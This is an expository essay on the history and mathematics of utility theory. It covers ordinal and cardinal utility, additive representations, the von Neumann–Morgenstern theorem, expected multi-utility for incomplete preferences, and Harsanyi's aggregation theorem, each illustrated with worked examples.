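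Economists were slow to absorb the result that only the ordering matters. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, blame Pareto's presentation, because he stated the result in the text of his *Manuel* but proved it only in a mathematical appendix. They illustrate it with five positions, each better than the one before, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The gaps are equal in the first series, grow in the second and alternate in the third, but all three are consistent with the same behaviour.

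Pareto had built much of his theory before he reached this result, and he never fully rebuilt it. Hicks and Allen set out to rebuild it by replacing marginal utility with the trade-off rate, which they named the marginal rate of substitution, and diminishing marginal utility with a condition on how that rate changes. The condition is that as a person gives up more of one good, each further unit takes more of the other good to replace. The shopper meets this condition. Starting from 6 apples and 3 loaves, she needs 0.6 of a loaf to make up for losing one apple, then 0.9 for the next, then 1.5, then 3. These amounts come from the indifference curve xy = 18, so they are the same whichever utility function we use.

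The old definition of complementary goods did not survive. Francis Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, show that the answer depends on the choice of function. For apples and bread:

- under xy, the marginal utility of bread is x, which rises with the number of apples, so the goods are complementary
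- under log(xy), it is 1/y, which doesn't depend on apples, so the goods are neither
- under −1/(xy), it is 1/(xy²), which falls as the number of apples rises, so the goods are competitive

All three functions represent the same preferences. Pareto had himself shown that the utility function was not unique, but he missed this consequence.

Giving up the size of utilities did not mean giving up measurement. Hicks and Allen derive a formula for how strongly the demand for a good responds to its price:

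price elasticity = k × income elasticity + (1 − k) × elasticity of substitution.

Here k is the share of income spent on the good. The income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of the good rise when income rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of the two goods changes along an indifference curve when the trade-off rate changes by 1%. For the shopper's apples, k is 1/2 and the other two numbers are both 1, so the price elasticity is 1, and she buys twice as many apples if their price halves.

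The formula also covers a poor household that buys less bread when bread gets cheaper. Suppose bread takes 60% of the household's income, the income elasticity is −1 because the household switches to better food when it can afford to, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The price elasticity is then −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so a lower price reduces the amount of bread it buys. None of these quantities requires a unit of utility.

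By 1937, Paul Samuelson could treat it as familiar that market behaviour gives us at best a system of indifference curves, which an infinite number of utility indexes could have produced. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) quotes the passage. In a later *Economica* article, Samuelson complained that even the latest analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He asked why anyone should believe Hicks and Allen's condition on trade-off rates, except that it leads to plausible demand in the market. His attempt to start from purchases instead led to the method, described earlier, of inferring preferences from budgets.

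### Rewards that add up

Suppose an agent chooses between two plans, each with two steps. Plan A yields a reward of 3 at each step, and plan B yields 5 and then 0. The agent prefers the plan with the higher total.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 | A |
| Square of the total | 36 | 25 | A |
| Total of the squares | 9 + 9 = 18 | 25 + 0 = 25 | B |

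Squaring the rewards reverses the choice, even though squaring is strictly increasing for non-negative numbers and nothing here is uncertain. This is consistent with the proof because the outcomes are whole plans, and the utility of a plan is its total reward. Squaring the totals is a monotonic transformation of that utility, so plan A stays ahead. Squaring the individual rewards keeps them in order (0, 3 and 5 become 0, 9 and 25), but it changes how much a 5 at one step can make up for a 0 at the other.

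We can therefore relabel the utilities of whole outcomes as long as their order stays the same, but we have less freedom with the rewards we add to get them. We can multiply every reward by the same positive number, which scales every total equally. We can also add a different constant at each step, because both plans gain the same amount. But we can't use a different multiplier for each step, because that can change which plan has the higher total. For example, doubling only the first reward gives plan A a total of 9 and plan B a total of 10.

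Adding a constant to every reward is sure to preserve the ordering of plans only if they all have the same number of steps. Suppose plan C has three steps, with rewards of 2, 2 and 1. Its total of 5 is below plan A's total of 6. If we add 2 to every reward, plan A's total rises to 10 and plan C's to 11, because plan C has three steps and plan A has only two.

### Additive representations

The same structure appears whenever an outcome has several parts. The parts may be steps in time, goods in a basket or features of a product. An additive representation is a utility function of the form

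u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the parts of x. Debreu in 1960, and then the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, worked out when preferences have such a representation.

If each part can vary over a continuous range and at least two parts matter, the functions are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. The multiplier must be the same for every part, but the constants may differ. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation, since we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. Equal gaps stay equal, but ratios change. For example, 10 and 20 in Celsius become 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit, and 68 is not twice 50.

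An increasing transformation of an additive utility is itself additive only if the transformation is a straight line. Suppose u is additive, f is increasing, and f(u) is also additive. Take an improvement in the first part that raises u by d. Because f(u) is additive, this improvement raises f(u) by the same amount whatever the other parts are. Changing the other parts changes the level of u from which the improvement starts, so f rises by the same amount over every step of size d, wherever the step begins. The only increasing functions with this property for every d are straight lines.

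The shopper's preferences have an additive utility function, log x + log y. The function xy represents the same preferences, but it is not a sum of one function of x and one of y. Her only additive utility functions are log x + log y and its positive affine transformations.

### Measuring equal steps with cars

Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, show how to construct an additive representation from comparisons between sure options. A student called Thierry wants to buy a sports car. We ask him to imagine a car that costs €16,500 and has an acceleration time of 29.5 seconds, and another that costs €17,500 and is the same in every other respect except acceleration. How fast must the second car be for him to find the two equally good? He answers 29.2 seconds. If his preferences are additive, then

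u₁(16,500) + u₂(29.5) = u₁(17,500) + u₂(29.2),

because the terms for the other features cancel out. So the improvement from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds is worth exactly as much to him as the saving from €17,500 to €16,500.

We then repeat the question, starting with a cheaper car that takes 29.2 seconds. He answers 28.9, so the improvement from 29.2 to 28.9 is worth the same saving. Continuing in this way gives the times 29.5, 29.2, 28.9, 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1, which are equally spaced in utility. Questions about slower cars add 30 and 31 seconds. Thierry's answers, which mention no utilities and involve no gambles, imply that a one-second improvement from 31 to 30 is worth the same to him as a 0.2-second improvement from 28.9 to 28.7.

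### When preferences are not additive

An agent's preferences can violate additivity. One requirement of additivity is independence, which means that if two options share a feature, changing that feature to the same new level in both must not change which option is better. Someone who likes milk with coffee but not with orange juice violates independence, because whether milk is an improvement depends on the drink.

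With only two parts, independence is not enough. In an exercise from Osborne and Rubinstein, a person compares flats by their number of rooms and their floor. She prefers:

- five rooms on floor 12 to four rooms on floor 20
- four rooms on floor 5 to two rooms on floor 12
- two rooms on floor 20 to five rooms on floor 5

These preferences fit a complete ranking in which more rooms and higher floors are always better, so independence can hold. They have a utility function, but not an additive one of the form f(rooms) + g(floor). With an additive function, the left-hand sides of the three comparisons would add up to f(5) + f(4) + f(2) + g(12) + g(5) + g(20), and the right-hand sides would add up to the same six terms. The left-hand total would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

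Debreu proved that independence for every group of parts is enough if at least three parts matter, the parts vary continuously and preferences are continuous. With two parts, we need a further condition that rules out patterns like the one for the flats.

When there are only a few possible levels, additive utilities can exist without being unique. Suppose the agent with the two-step plans has three possible rewards at each step, and we fix the lowest at 0 and the middle one at 3. If the highest is r, the possible totals are 0, 3, r, 6, 3 + r and 2r, in that order for any r between 3 and 6. The agent's choices therefore show that the gap between the middle and highest rewards is smaller than the gap between the lowest and the middle, but not how much smaller. Thierry's answers are more precise because he can name any time.

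### Comparing one improvement with another

We could also start with judgements about improvements. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, considers judgements such as "changing from x₁ to x₂ brings a greater benefit than changing from y₁ to y₂". He credits Franz Alt with first deriving a utility function from such comparisons, in 1936. With such a function u, the first change is at least as good as the second exactly when u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ u(y₂) − u(y₁).

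The comparisons must be consistent. If one change is better than another, undoing the first must be worse than undoing the second. If two successive changes are each at least as good as their counterparts in another successive pair, the first pair's combined change must be at least as good as the second's, whichever way we match them. Theorems of this type also require the comparisons to be complete, and they usually assume enough outcomes that we can match any change with an equal one starting from another outcome. The utility function is then unique up to a positive affine transformation, because any other transformation would make some equal gaps unequal.

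Pivato drops the assumption of completeness. In one of his examples, we can measure each utility only to within an error of ε. Comparing two changes involves four measurements, so we can be sure that one is better only if its measured gain is larger by more than 4ε. If the difference is smaller, the two changes are incomparable.

In *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, Moscati argues that the modern idea that differences in utility are meaningful came out of a discussion Pareto began about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another. That debate was most intense between 1934 and 1938. Histories of economics often date the idea to before Pareto.

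An ordinalist might reply that people choose outcomes, not changes. But Pivato points out that we can express a comparison of changes as a choice between two-period plans, if later periods count as much as earlier ones. Suppose an agent thinks that going from plain cheese to pepperoni is a bigger improvement than going from pepperoni to both toppings. In terms of utilities, this means

u(pepperoni) − u(cheese) > u(both) − u(pepperoni),

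which we can rearrange as

u(pepperoni) + u(pepperoni) > u(both) + u(cheese).

So the agent should choose pepperoni on two evenings over both toppings on one evening and plain cheese on the other. With utilities of 0, 3 and 5, this is the choice between plan A and plan B.

The choice supports the comparison only if the two evenings are independent. Someone who gets bored of eating the same pizza twice might choose both toppings one evening and plain cheese the other for variety. That choice would not show that adding the second topping was the bigger improvement.

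### Can certain choices reveal magnitudes?

The car example suggests that preferences over sure options can contain information about the sizes of gaps between them. Thierry's answers concern only sure options, but they could have shown that his preferences were not additive. If his preferences are additive, every additive representation of them gives one improvement in acceleration the same value as another, so whether those two gaps are equal is a fact about his preferences.

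An ordinalist can accept all of this and point out that we chose to represent Thierry's preferences by a sum. If we replace the total u with e^u, we get a product of one term for each feature. The product predicts the same choices, but acceleration times whose utilities were equally spaced in the sum no longer have equally spaced values. No choice he makes could show that the sum is correct and the product is wrong.

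The reply is that the same is true of length. We could label each rod with e raised to the power of its length, and multiply the labels when we lay rods end to end. Every prediction would still be correct, but nobody concludes from this that rods have no definite lengths. Adding is a convention in both cases, but it represents a real pattern in how things combine.

This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but preferences may contain more than one such pattern. Suppose the shopper ranks baskets for a single day by xy, and ranks two-day plans by adding the square root of xy for each day. Her choices within a day have the additive representation log x + log y, in which each extra 12 of income adds less than the one before. In the additive representation of her choices across days, each extra 12 adds the same amount. Both representations come from choices between certain outcomes, and both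 are unique up to a positive affine transformation, but they give different gaps between the same baskets. The first reflects how she trades apples for bread, and the second reflects how she trades a better Monday for a worse Tuesday, so neither is obviously the measure of her utility in general.

Attempts to measure utility from spending have depended on assumptions of this kind. In a 1927 essay on measuring marginal utility, in the collection *Economic essays*, Irving Fisher compares average families in two imaginary countries, Oddland and Evenland, with the same food rations. He assumes that how much a family wants one more unit of food depends only on how much food it already has, not on its housing or its neighbours, so both families want the next unit equally. If food costs twice as much in one country, an extra coin buys half as much of it there, so money has half the marginal utility.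 For someone with the shopper's preferences, Fisher's assumption selects log x + log y over xy, because under xy the marginal utility of each good depends on the amount of the other.

Samuelson's 1937 method used time instead of goods. He imagined a person with stable tastes who spends money over a period at constant prices and maximises the sum of the utilities of spending at each moment, discounting later utilities at a constant rate. How the person spreads the spending then reveals the shape of the utility function. Fievet argues that Samuelson never found this convincing as an account of people's minds. The method yields magnitudes because it has the person add utilities across time, which Samuelson regarded as an arbitrary assumption about behaviour.

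Fievet also notes a later objection, based on work by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, that different utility functions can represent the same preferences over time if we change the discount rate to match. Their result concerns single rewards at single dates. Suppose a person's utility for money is the amount itself, and a delay of one year multiplies utility by a discount factor of 0.9. The person prefers 100 now to 110 in a year, because 100 is more than 99. If we square both the utility of money and the discount factor, the person still prefers 100 now, because 10,000 is more than 12,100 × 0.81 = 9,801. When a plan has rewards at several dates, squaring can change the ranking, as it did for plans A and B. So Samuelson's method needs choices between whole streams of spending, and it works only if the person ranks those streams by a discounted sum.

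Even then, the resulting utilities describe how the person makes tradeoffs between different moments, and they may differ from the utilities whose average determines the person's choices among gambles.

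## Why do the sizes of utilities matter under uncertainty?

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. It must choose between B for certain and a lottery with an even chance of A or C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent takes B, which has 0.6. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the order, so the agent's choices between certain outcomes don't change. But the lottery's expected utility is still 0.5, now more than B's 0.36, so the agent takes the lottery.

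Squaring left A and C where they were but moved B from above the halfway point between them to below it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if nothing about the agent determined which side of halfway B is on, the option with the highest expected utility would often depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty can determine where B lies between A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

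### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives it a probability of 1, and the prize in a lottery can be another lottery. The theorem has five axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other three are, for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some lottery between L and N is better than M, and another is worse than M.
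- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a lottery that gives L with some probability, and otherwise N, is at least as good as one that gives M with the same probability, and otherwise N.
- Reduction: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. Any two such functions differ only by a positive affine transformation.

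The words "exactly when" in the independence axiom are necessary. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the axiom in one direction only, from L and M to the mixtures, and an example in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) shows that this is too weak. Someone might prefer A for certain to any lottery that carries a risk of C, and be indifferent between all the lotteries that do. These preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other four axioms. But any utility function that ranks A above C gives a 99% chance of A a higher expected utility than a 1% chance, so no utility function fits these preferences.

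### From preferences to expected utility

We can build the utility function from the best and worst outcomes, following *Preferences and Utility*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence. Let A be the best of finitely many outcomes and C the worst, with A strictly better than C.

A higher chance of A, with C otherwise, is always better. By independence, a lottery with a chance p of A is better than C for certain, because the two differ only in having A or C with probability p. We can produce a smaller chance q of A by giving the agent this lottery with probability q/p and C otherwise. This sometimes replaces the lottery with C, which is worse, so by independence the result is worse than the original lottery.

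For any outcome x between A and C, the agent therefore prefers x when the chance of A is low and the lottery when it is high. The agent must be indifferent at the point where the preference switches. If x were still strictly better there, then by continuity a lottery with a slightly higher chance of A would also be worse than x, and the switch would come later. The same argument rules out the lottery being strictly better. We set u(x) to the chance of A at the switching point, which makes u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

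Suppose the switching point for B is 0.6, and consider a lottery with a 20% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. By independence, we can replace B with its equivalent, a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. By reduction, the overall chance of A is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the lottery's expected utility. We can convert every lottery into a chance of A in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

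Some preferences have no such function. An agent might prefer B to every lottery between A and C, however small the chance of C, which violates continuity. Independence fails in a well-known pattern that Maurice Allais presented in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If we write out the expected utilities and cancel the common terms, the first preference requires

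0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($2.5m) + 0.01 × u($0),

and the second requires the opposite. No choice of sizes can explain both preferences.

### Why the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation

Let u be any function whose expected value ranks the agent's lotteries correctly. Write b for the best outcome, w for the worst, and p(x) for the chance of b at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery between b and w. The two options must have the same expected utility, so

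u(x) = u(w) + p(x) × (u(b) − u(w)).

If v also ranks the lotteries correctly, it satisfies the same equation, with v in place of u. The number p(x) is the same in both equations because it comes from the agent's preferences. Solving the first equation for p(x) and substituting it into the second gives

v(x) = k × u(x) + c,

where k = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and c = v(w) − k × u(w). Since b is better than w under both functions, k is positive, so v is a positive affine transformation of u.

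Conversely, every positive affine transformation keeps all lotteries in the same order. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it changes a lottery's expected utility from E to kE + c, with k > 0.

We can always set the utility of the worst outcome, w, to 0 and that of the best, b, to 1. With n outcomes, the agent's preferences over lotteries therefore add at most n − 2 numbers to the ordering, one for each outcome in between, and fewer if there are ties, because equally good outcomes share a number. To estimate p(x), the number for outcome x, we first offer the agent a choice between x and an even chance of b or w. We then raise or lower the chance of b depending on the answer, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten answers locate p(x) to within 0.001.

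The two agents described earlier rank plain cheese, pepperoni and both toppings in the same order, but one has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has utilities of 1, 10 and 11. For the first agent, pepperoni is as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of both toppings and plain cheese otherwise. For the second, the chance of both toppings must be 90% for the lottery to be as good as pepperoni. If the chance is 70%, the first agent takes the lottery and the second takes the pepperoni pizza.

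Any monotonic transformation that is not affine on the outcomes reverses some choices in the same way. It must change p(x) for some outcome x, and the choice between x and the lottery reverses whenever the chance of b lies between the old value and the new one. In the opening example, squaring lowers B's value from 0.6 to 0.36, which reverses the choice whenever the chance of A is between 36% and 60%.

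The scale can also extend to outcomes better than A. If the agent prefers D to A, and is indifferent between A and an even chance of D or C, then D has a utility of 2. The utilities of A, B and C stay the same.

### What the ordering settles by itself

The ordering does settle some choices between lotteries. Consider three lotteries over A, B and C.

| Chances of A, B and C | Chance of A | Chance of B or better |
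|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

We can rewrite a lottery's expected utility as

u(C) + (chance of B or better) × (u(B) − u(C)) + (chance of A) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Both gaps are positive for any utility function that respects the ordering. The lottery in the first row has a higher chance of A than the lottery in the second row, and a higher chance of B or better, so its expected utility is higher whatever the sizes of the gaps. This is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of a result at least as good as that outcome, and for at least one outcome that chance is strictly higher.

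Neither the first lottery nor the third dominates the other, because the first has a higher chance of A but the third has a higher chance of B or better. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the first lottery's expected utility minus the third's is 0.1 × (1 − u(B)) − 0.1 × u(B), which is positive only if u(B) is below 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to any number of outcomes. If neither lottery dominates, each has a higher chance than the other of reaching some level. We can then give either one the higher expected utility by making the utility gap just below the level where it has the better chance large enough. So the ordering settles a comparison exactly when one lottery dominates the other, apart from lotteries with identical chances. With two outcomes, the ordering settles every comparison, because the lottery with the higher chance of the better outcome is always preferred. With three, it never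 settles whether B is better than a lottery that gives either A or C, with some chance of each.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of outcomes, n, grows. If we pick two lotteries at random, with every way of dividing up the probabilities equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n. We can show this by subtracting the second lottery's probability of each outcome from the first's and adding up the differences, starting from the best outcome. The first lottery dominates if the running total stays positive until it reaches zero at the end. If we arrange the differences in a circle, the running total stays positive from exactly one starting point, the one just after the total reaches its lowest value. Each starting point is equally likely to be the best outcome, so the first lottery dominates with probability 1/n, and so does the second. The ordering alone therefore determines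 which lottery is better for two-thirds of pairs when there are three outcomes, a fifth when there are ten, and one in 250 when there are 500.

A complete preference graph over outcomes thus leaves the graph over lotteries incomplete. Each choice of sizes completes it in a different way.

### Preferences that stay incomplete over lotteries

An agent doesn't have to have a single set of utility sizes. Suppose a committee has two members who both prefer A to B and B to C. On a scale where A is 1 and C is 0, B has a utility of 0.6 for one member and 0.36 for the other. If the committee acts only when neither member objects, it has complete preferences over the outcomes. It prefers B to a lottery between A and C when the chance of A is 36% or less, prefers the lottery when the chance is 60% or more, and has no preference when the chance is between those values.

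Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic expected utility theory for incomplete preferences. He looked for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it. Such a function has the same defect as the order-preserving functions described earlier: it also ranks lotteries that the agent can't compare.

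Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using several functions. McCarthy and colleagues state their result for lotteries over a set of outcomes that is compact, a condition that every finite set meets. Suppose preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and rank every lottery as at least as good as itself. Suppose they also survive limits, so that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the lotteries they converge to. Then there is a set of continuous utility functions such that

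L is at least as good as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every function in the set.

The proof is easiest to picture with finitely many outcomes. We can describe each comparison by the differences between the two lotteries' probabilities. Going from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) adds 0.1 to the chance of A and takes 0.1 from the chance of C. Under independence, the agent's verdict depends only on these differences, and we can add acceptable changes together or scale them up or down. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone, and the limit condition means the cone includes its boundary. For any change outside the cone, we can place a flat surface through the origin with the cone on one side and the change on the other. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function under which the acceptable changes never lower expected utility but the change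 outside the cone does.

With three outcomes, two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences that come from dominance alone. One gives 1 to A and 0 to the others, so its expected value is the chance of A. The other gives 1 to both A and B, and 0 to C, so its expected value is the chance of B or better.

Lotteries can also distinguish committees that behave identically when outcomes are certain. Earlier we met one pizza committee with a pepperoni specialist and a mushroom specialist, and another whose members like both toppings but disagree about which is better. Both accept the same swaps among the four pizzas. Suppose the members have these utilities:

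| | Plain cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both toppings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mushroom specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers pepperoni, likes both | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prefers mushroom, likes both | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose each committee must choose between pepperoni for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of mushroom and a 60% chance of plain cheese. The members who like both toppings agree on pepperoni, since even the one who prefers mushroom gets a utility of 1 from pepperoni and only 0.8 from the lottery. The specialists disagree, because pepperoni is worth nothing to the mushroom specialist, who prefers the lottery. So the two committees represent different preferences over lotteries.

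McCarthy and colleagues give a uniqueness result very similar to one by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. For finitely many outcomes, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries exactly when they generate the same larger set. This larger set contains every function we can make by adding constants, multiplying functions by positive numbers and adding functions together, along with all the limits of such functions. The specialists' functions generate those of the other committee, since the third row of the table is twice the first plus the second. The other committee's functions don't generate the specialists', because any function made from the last two rows ranks mushroom above plain cheese or ties all four pizzas, and the pepperoni specialist's function does neither.

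Incompleteness affects how we price a risk. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount of money the agent considers equally good. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, note that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no such amount, and propose using the set of sure amounts at least as good as the lottery and the set of those at most as good. Suppose a committee has two members, one who values money at its face value and one who values it at its square root, and the lottery is an even chance of 100 or nothing. The first member considers the lottery as good as 50, and the second considers it as good as 25. The committee prefers the lottery to 25 or less, prefers 50 or more to the lottery, and has no preference for amounts in between because its members disagree.

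Rudloff and Ulus distinguish this kind of incompleteness from another, in which the agent can compare all the outcomes but is unsure of the probabilities. If someone values money at its face value, but knows only that a ticket's chance of paying 100 is between 40% and 60%, they may be unable to rank the ticket against any sure amount between 40 and 60. Representing such preferences requires a set of probabilities instead of a set of utility functions.

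Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether the limit condition could be replaced by a weaker one that concerns only the straight line of mixtures between two lotteries. The weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but McCarthy and colleagues prove that it isn't enough when there are infinitely many. They leave open whether a condition of intermediate strength would work.

Independence is the main assumption in these theorems. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that it gives a form of expected utility representation if every lottery is at least as good as itself, even without completeness, transitivity or continuity. Adding these properties back makes the representation simpler. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) extends this kind of result to any set of outcomes, if each lottery has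 only finitely many possible outcomes.

### Relabelling after the average

The sizes of utilities matter because we average them. If we relabel the averages instead, no choice changes.

| | B for certain | Even chance of A or C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
| Square of expected utility | 0.36 | 0.25 | B |
| Expected value of squared utilities | 0.36 | 0.5 | Lottery |

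If we treat lotteries themselves as the outcomes, only their ordering matters, so we can apply any monotonic transformation to their expected utilities, just as we could to the total reward of a plan in the last section. The sizes of the utilities of A, B and C are meaningful only if we require a lottery's utility to be their probability-weighted average.

### Rules that use only the ordering

Some rules for choosing under uncertainty don't average utilities. Maximin, for example, compares lotteries by their worst possible outcomes, so it selects B over any lottery with some chance of C, whatever the sizes of the utilities. But it ranks the three lotteries in the dominance table equally, because C is the worst possible outcome of each, even though the first dominates the second.

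A quantile rule ranks options by the outcome at a fixed point in the distribution instead of at its bottom end. The median, for example, is the first outcome, counting from the worst, at which the probabilities add up to at least half. An agent using the median prefers a gamble with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, but prefers B if the chances of A and C are swapped. It makes these choices whether C is slightly worse than B or a catastrophe.

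Charles Manski studied agents who maximise a quantile in 1988, and Marzena Rostek gave axioms for such choices in 2010, with maximin as an extreme case. Relabelling utilities doesn't affect these rules. For example, the median outcome stays the median, so a relabelling f changes its utility from m to f(m). Averages lack this property, since the average of the squares is not usually the square of the average. Christopher Chambers proved in 2009 that, given a continuity condition and respect for dominance, quantiles are the only summaries of a distribution with this property.

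The median rule is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. An agent using it prefers a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. Now suppose the agent has a 40% chance of getting C whichever option it picks. The first option then has a 36% chance of giving A, so its median is C. The second has a 60% chance of giving B, so its median is B. The agent now prefers the second option, even though we changed both options in the same way.

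### Pure and mixed strategies in games

In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The sizes of the players' utilities matter when players randomise. If each player picks an action for certain, checking for an equilibrium only requires comparing sure outcomes, so the ordering of each player's utilities is enough.

Suppose a smuggler can ship goods or stay at home, and an inspector can search the port or not. Shipping gives the smuggler a utility of 4 if the inspector doesn't search and 0 if the inspector does, while staying at home gives 1 either way. The inspector gets 1 for searching when the smuggler ships, 1 for not searching when the smuggler stays at home, and 0 otherwise. No pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If the smuggler ships, the inspector should search. But if the inspector searches, the smuggler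 should stay at home. The inspector then shouldn't search, so the smuggler should ship.

There is an equilibrium in which both randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If q is the probability of no search, shipping gives the smuggler an expected utility of 4q, which equals the utility of not shipping, 1, when q is 1/4. The inspector therefore searches 75% of the time. Squaring the smuggler's utilities changes them to 16, 0 and 1, so the smuggler is indifferent when q is 1/16 and the inspector searches about 94% of the time. The smuggler ships half the time in both cases, because that probability depends on the inspector's utilities, which haven't changed.

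### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

The theorem fixes the relative sizes of an agent's utilities, but people disagree about what those sizes measure. One view is that they measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. On that view, if A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the improvement from C to B matters one and a half times as much to the agent as the improvement from B to A.

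Another account fits the same choices. Suppose the strengths of the agent's desires for A, B and C are 1, 0.36 and 0, so the improvement from B to A matters more to it than the improvement from C to B. Suppose also that the agent is cautious and ranks lotteries by the average of the square roots of these strengths, which are 1, 0.6 and 0. It then ranks every lottery over A, B and C exactly as the first agent does. Its von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities combine how much it wants things with how it feels about risk, and its choices among these lotteries can't show how much each contributes.

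The founders of the theory mostly avoided the first view. Quiggin (2002) reports in *Expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the sizes had any normative significance. He also quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned in 1954 against confusing their utility with the "now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Daniel Ellsberg argued in the same year that the new utility and the older idea of measurable satisfaction were different concepts, defined by different operations that need not agree. The economist William Baumol summed up a similar view in the title of a 1958 article, "The Cardinal Utility Which is Ordinal", where "cardinal" means that the relative sizes of differences are meaningful.

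Attitudes to risk often come from how much people want the outcomes. In an example from *Preferences and Utility*, Chris has $29, badly wants a toy that costs $30, and would also like one that costs $20. Chris is happy to bet $9 against $1 on a coin toss, because winning pays for the $30 toy and losing still leaves enough for the $20 one. Chris needn't enjoy gambling to accept this bet. If Chris did enjoy it, the thrill would have to be part of the outcome, since an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent.

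The economist John Harsanyi made the question important for ethics with his Aggregation Theorem of 1955, which Greaves sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem assumes that we can rank lotteries by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall, and that all these rankings satisfy the expected utility axioms. It also assumes a Pareto condition, under which a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with suitable units for each person. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being.

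Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of these utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being, as with the cautious agent, and we are comparing two policies for Ann and Ben.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's well-being | 1 | 0.36 |
| Ben's well-being | 0 | 0.36 |
| Total well-being | 1 | 0.72 |
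| Total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | 1 | 1.2 |

A utilitarian prefers X, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for Y. That sum gives extra weight to gains for badly off people, as prioritarians do. Sen accepted that the utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but said "there is no obligation" to use them whenever we discuss welfare. Harsanyi replied that refusing to call them welfare, while still using them to choose policies, would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

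Comparing utilities between people is a separate problem. Each person's utility function has its own arbitrary unit, so the theorem does not make one unit of Ann's utility equal to one unit of Ben's. Weymark's chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012, first published in 1991) therefore describes Harsanyi's results as leading to "weighted utilitarian" rules.

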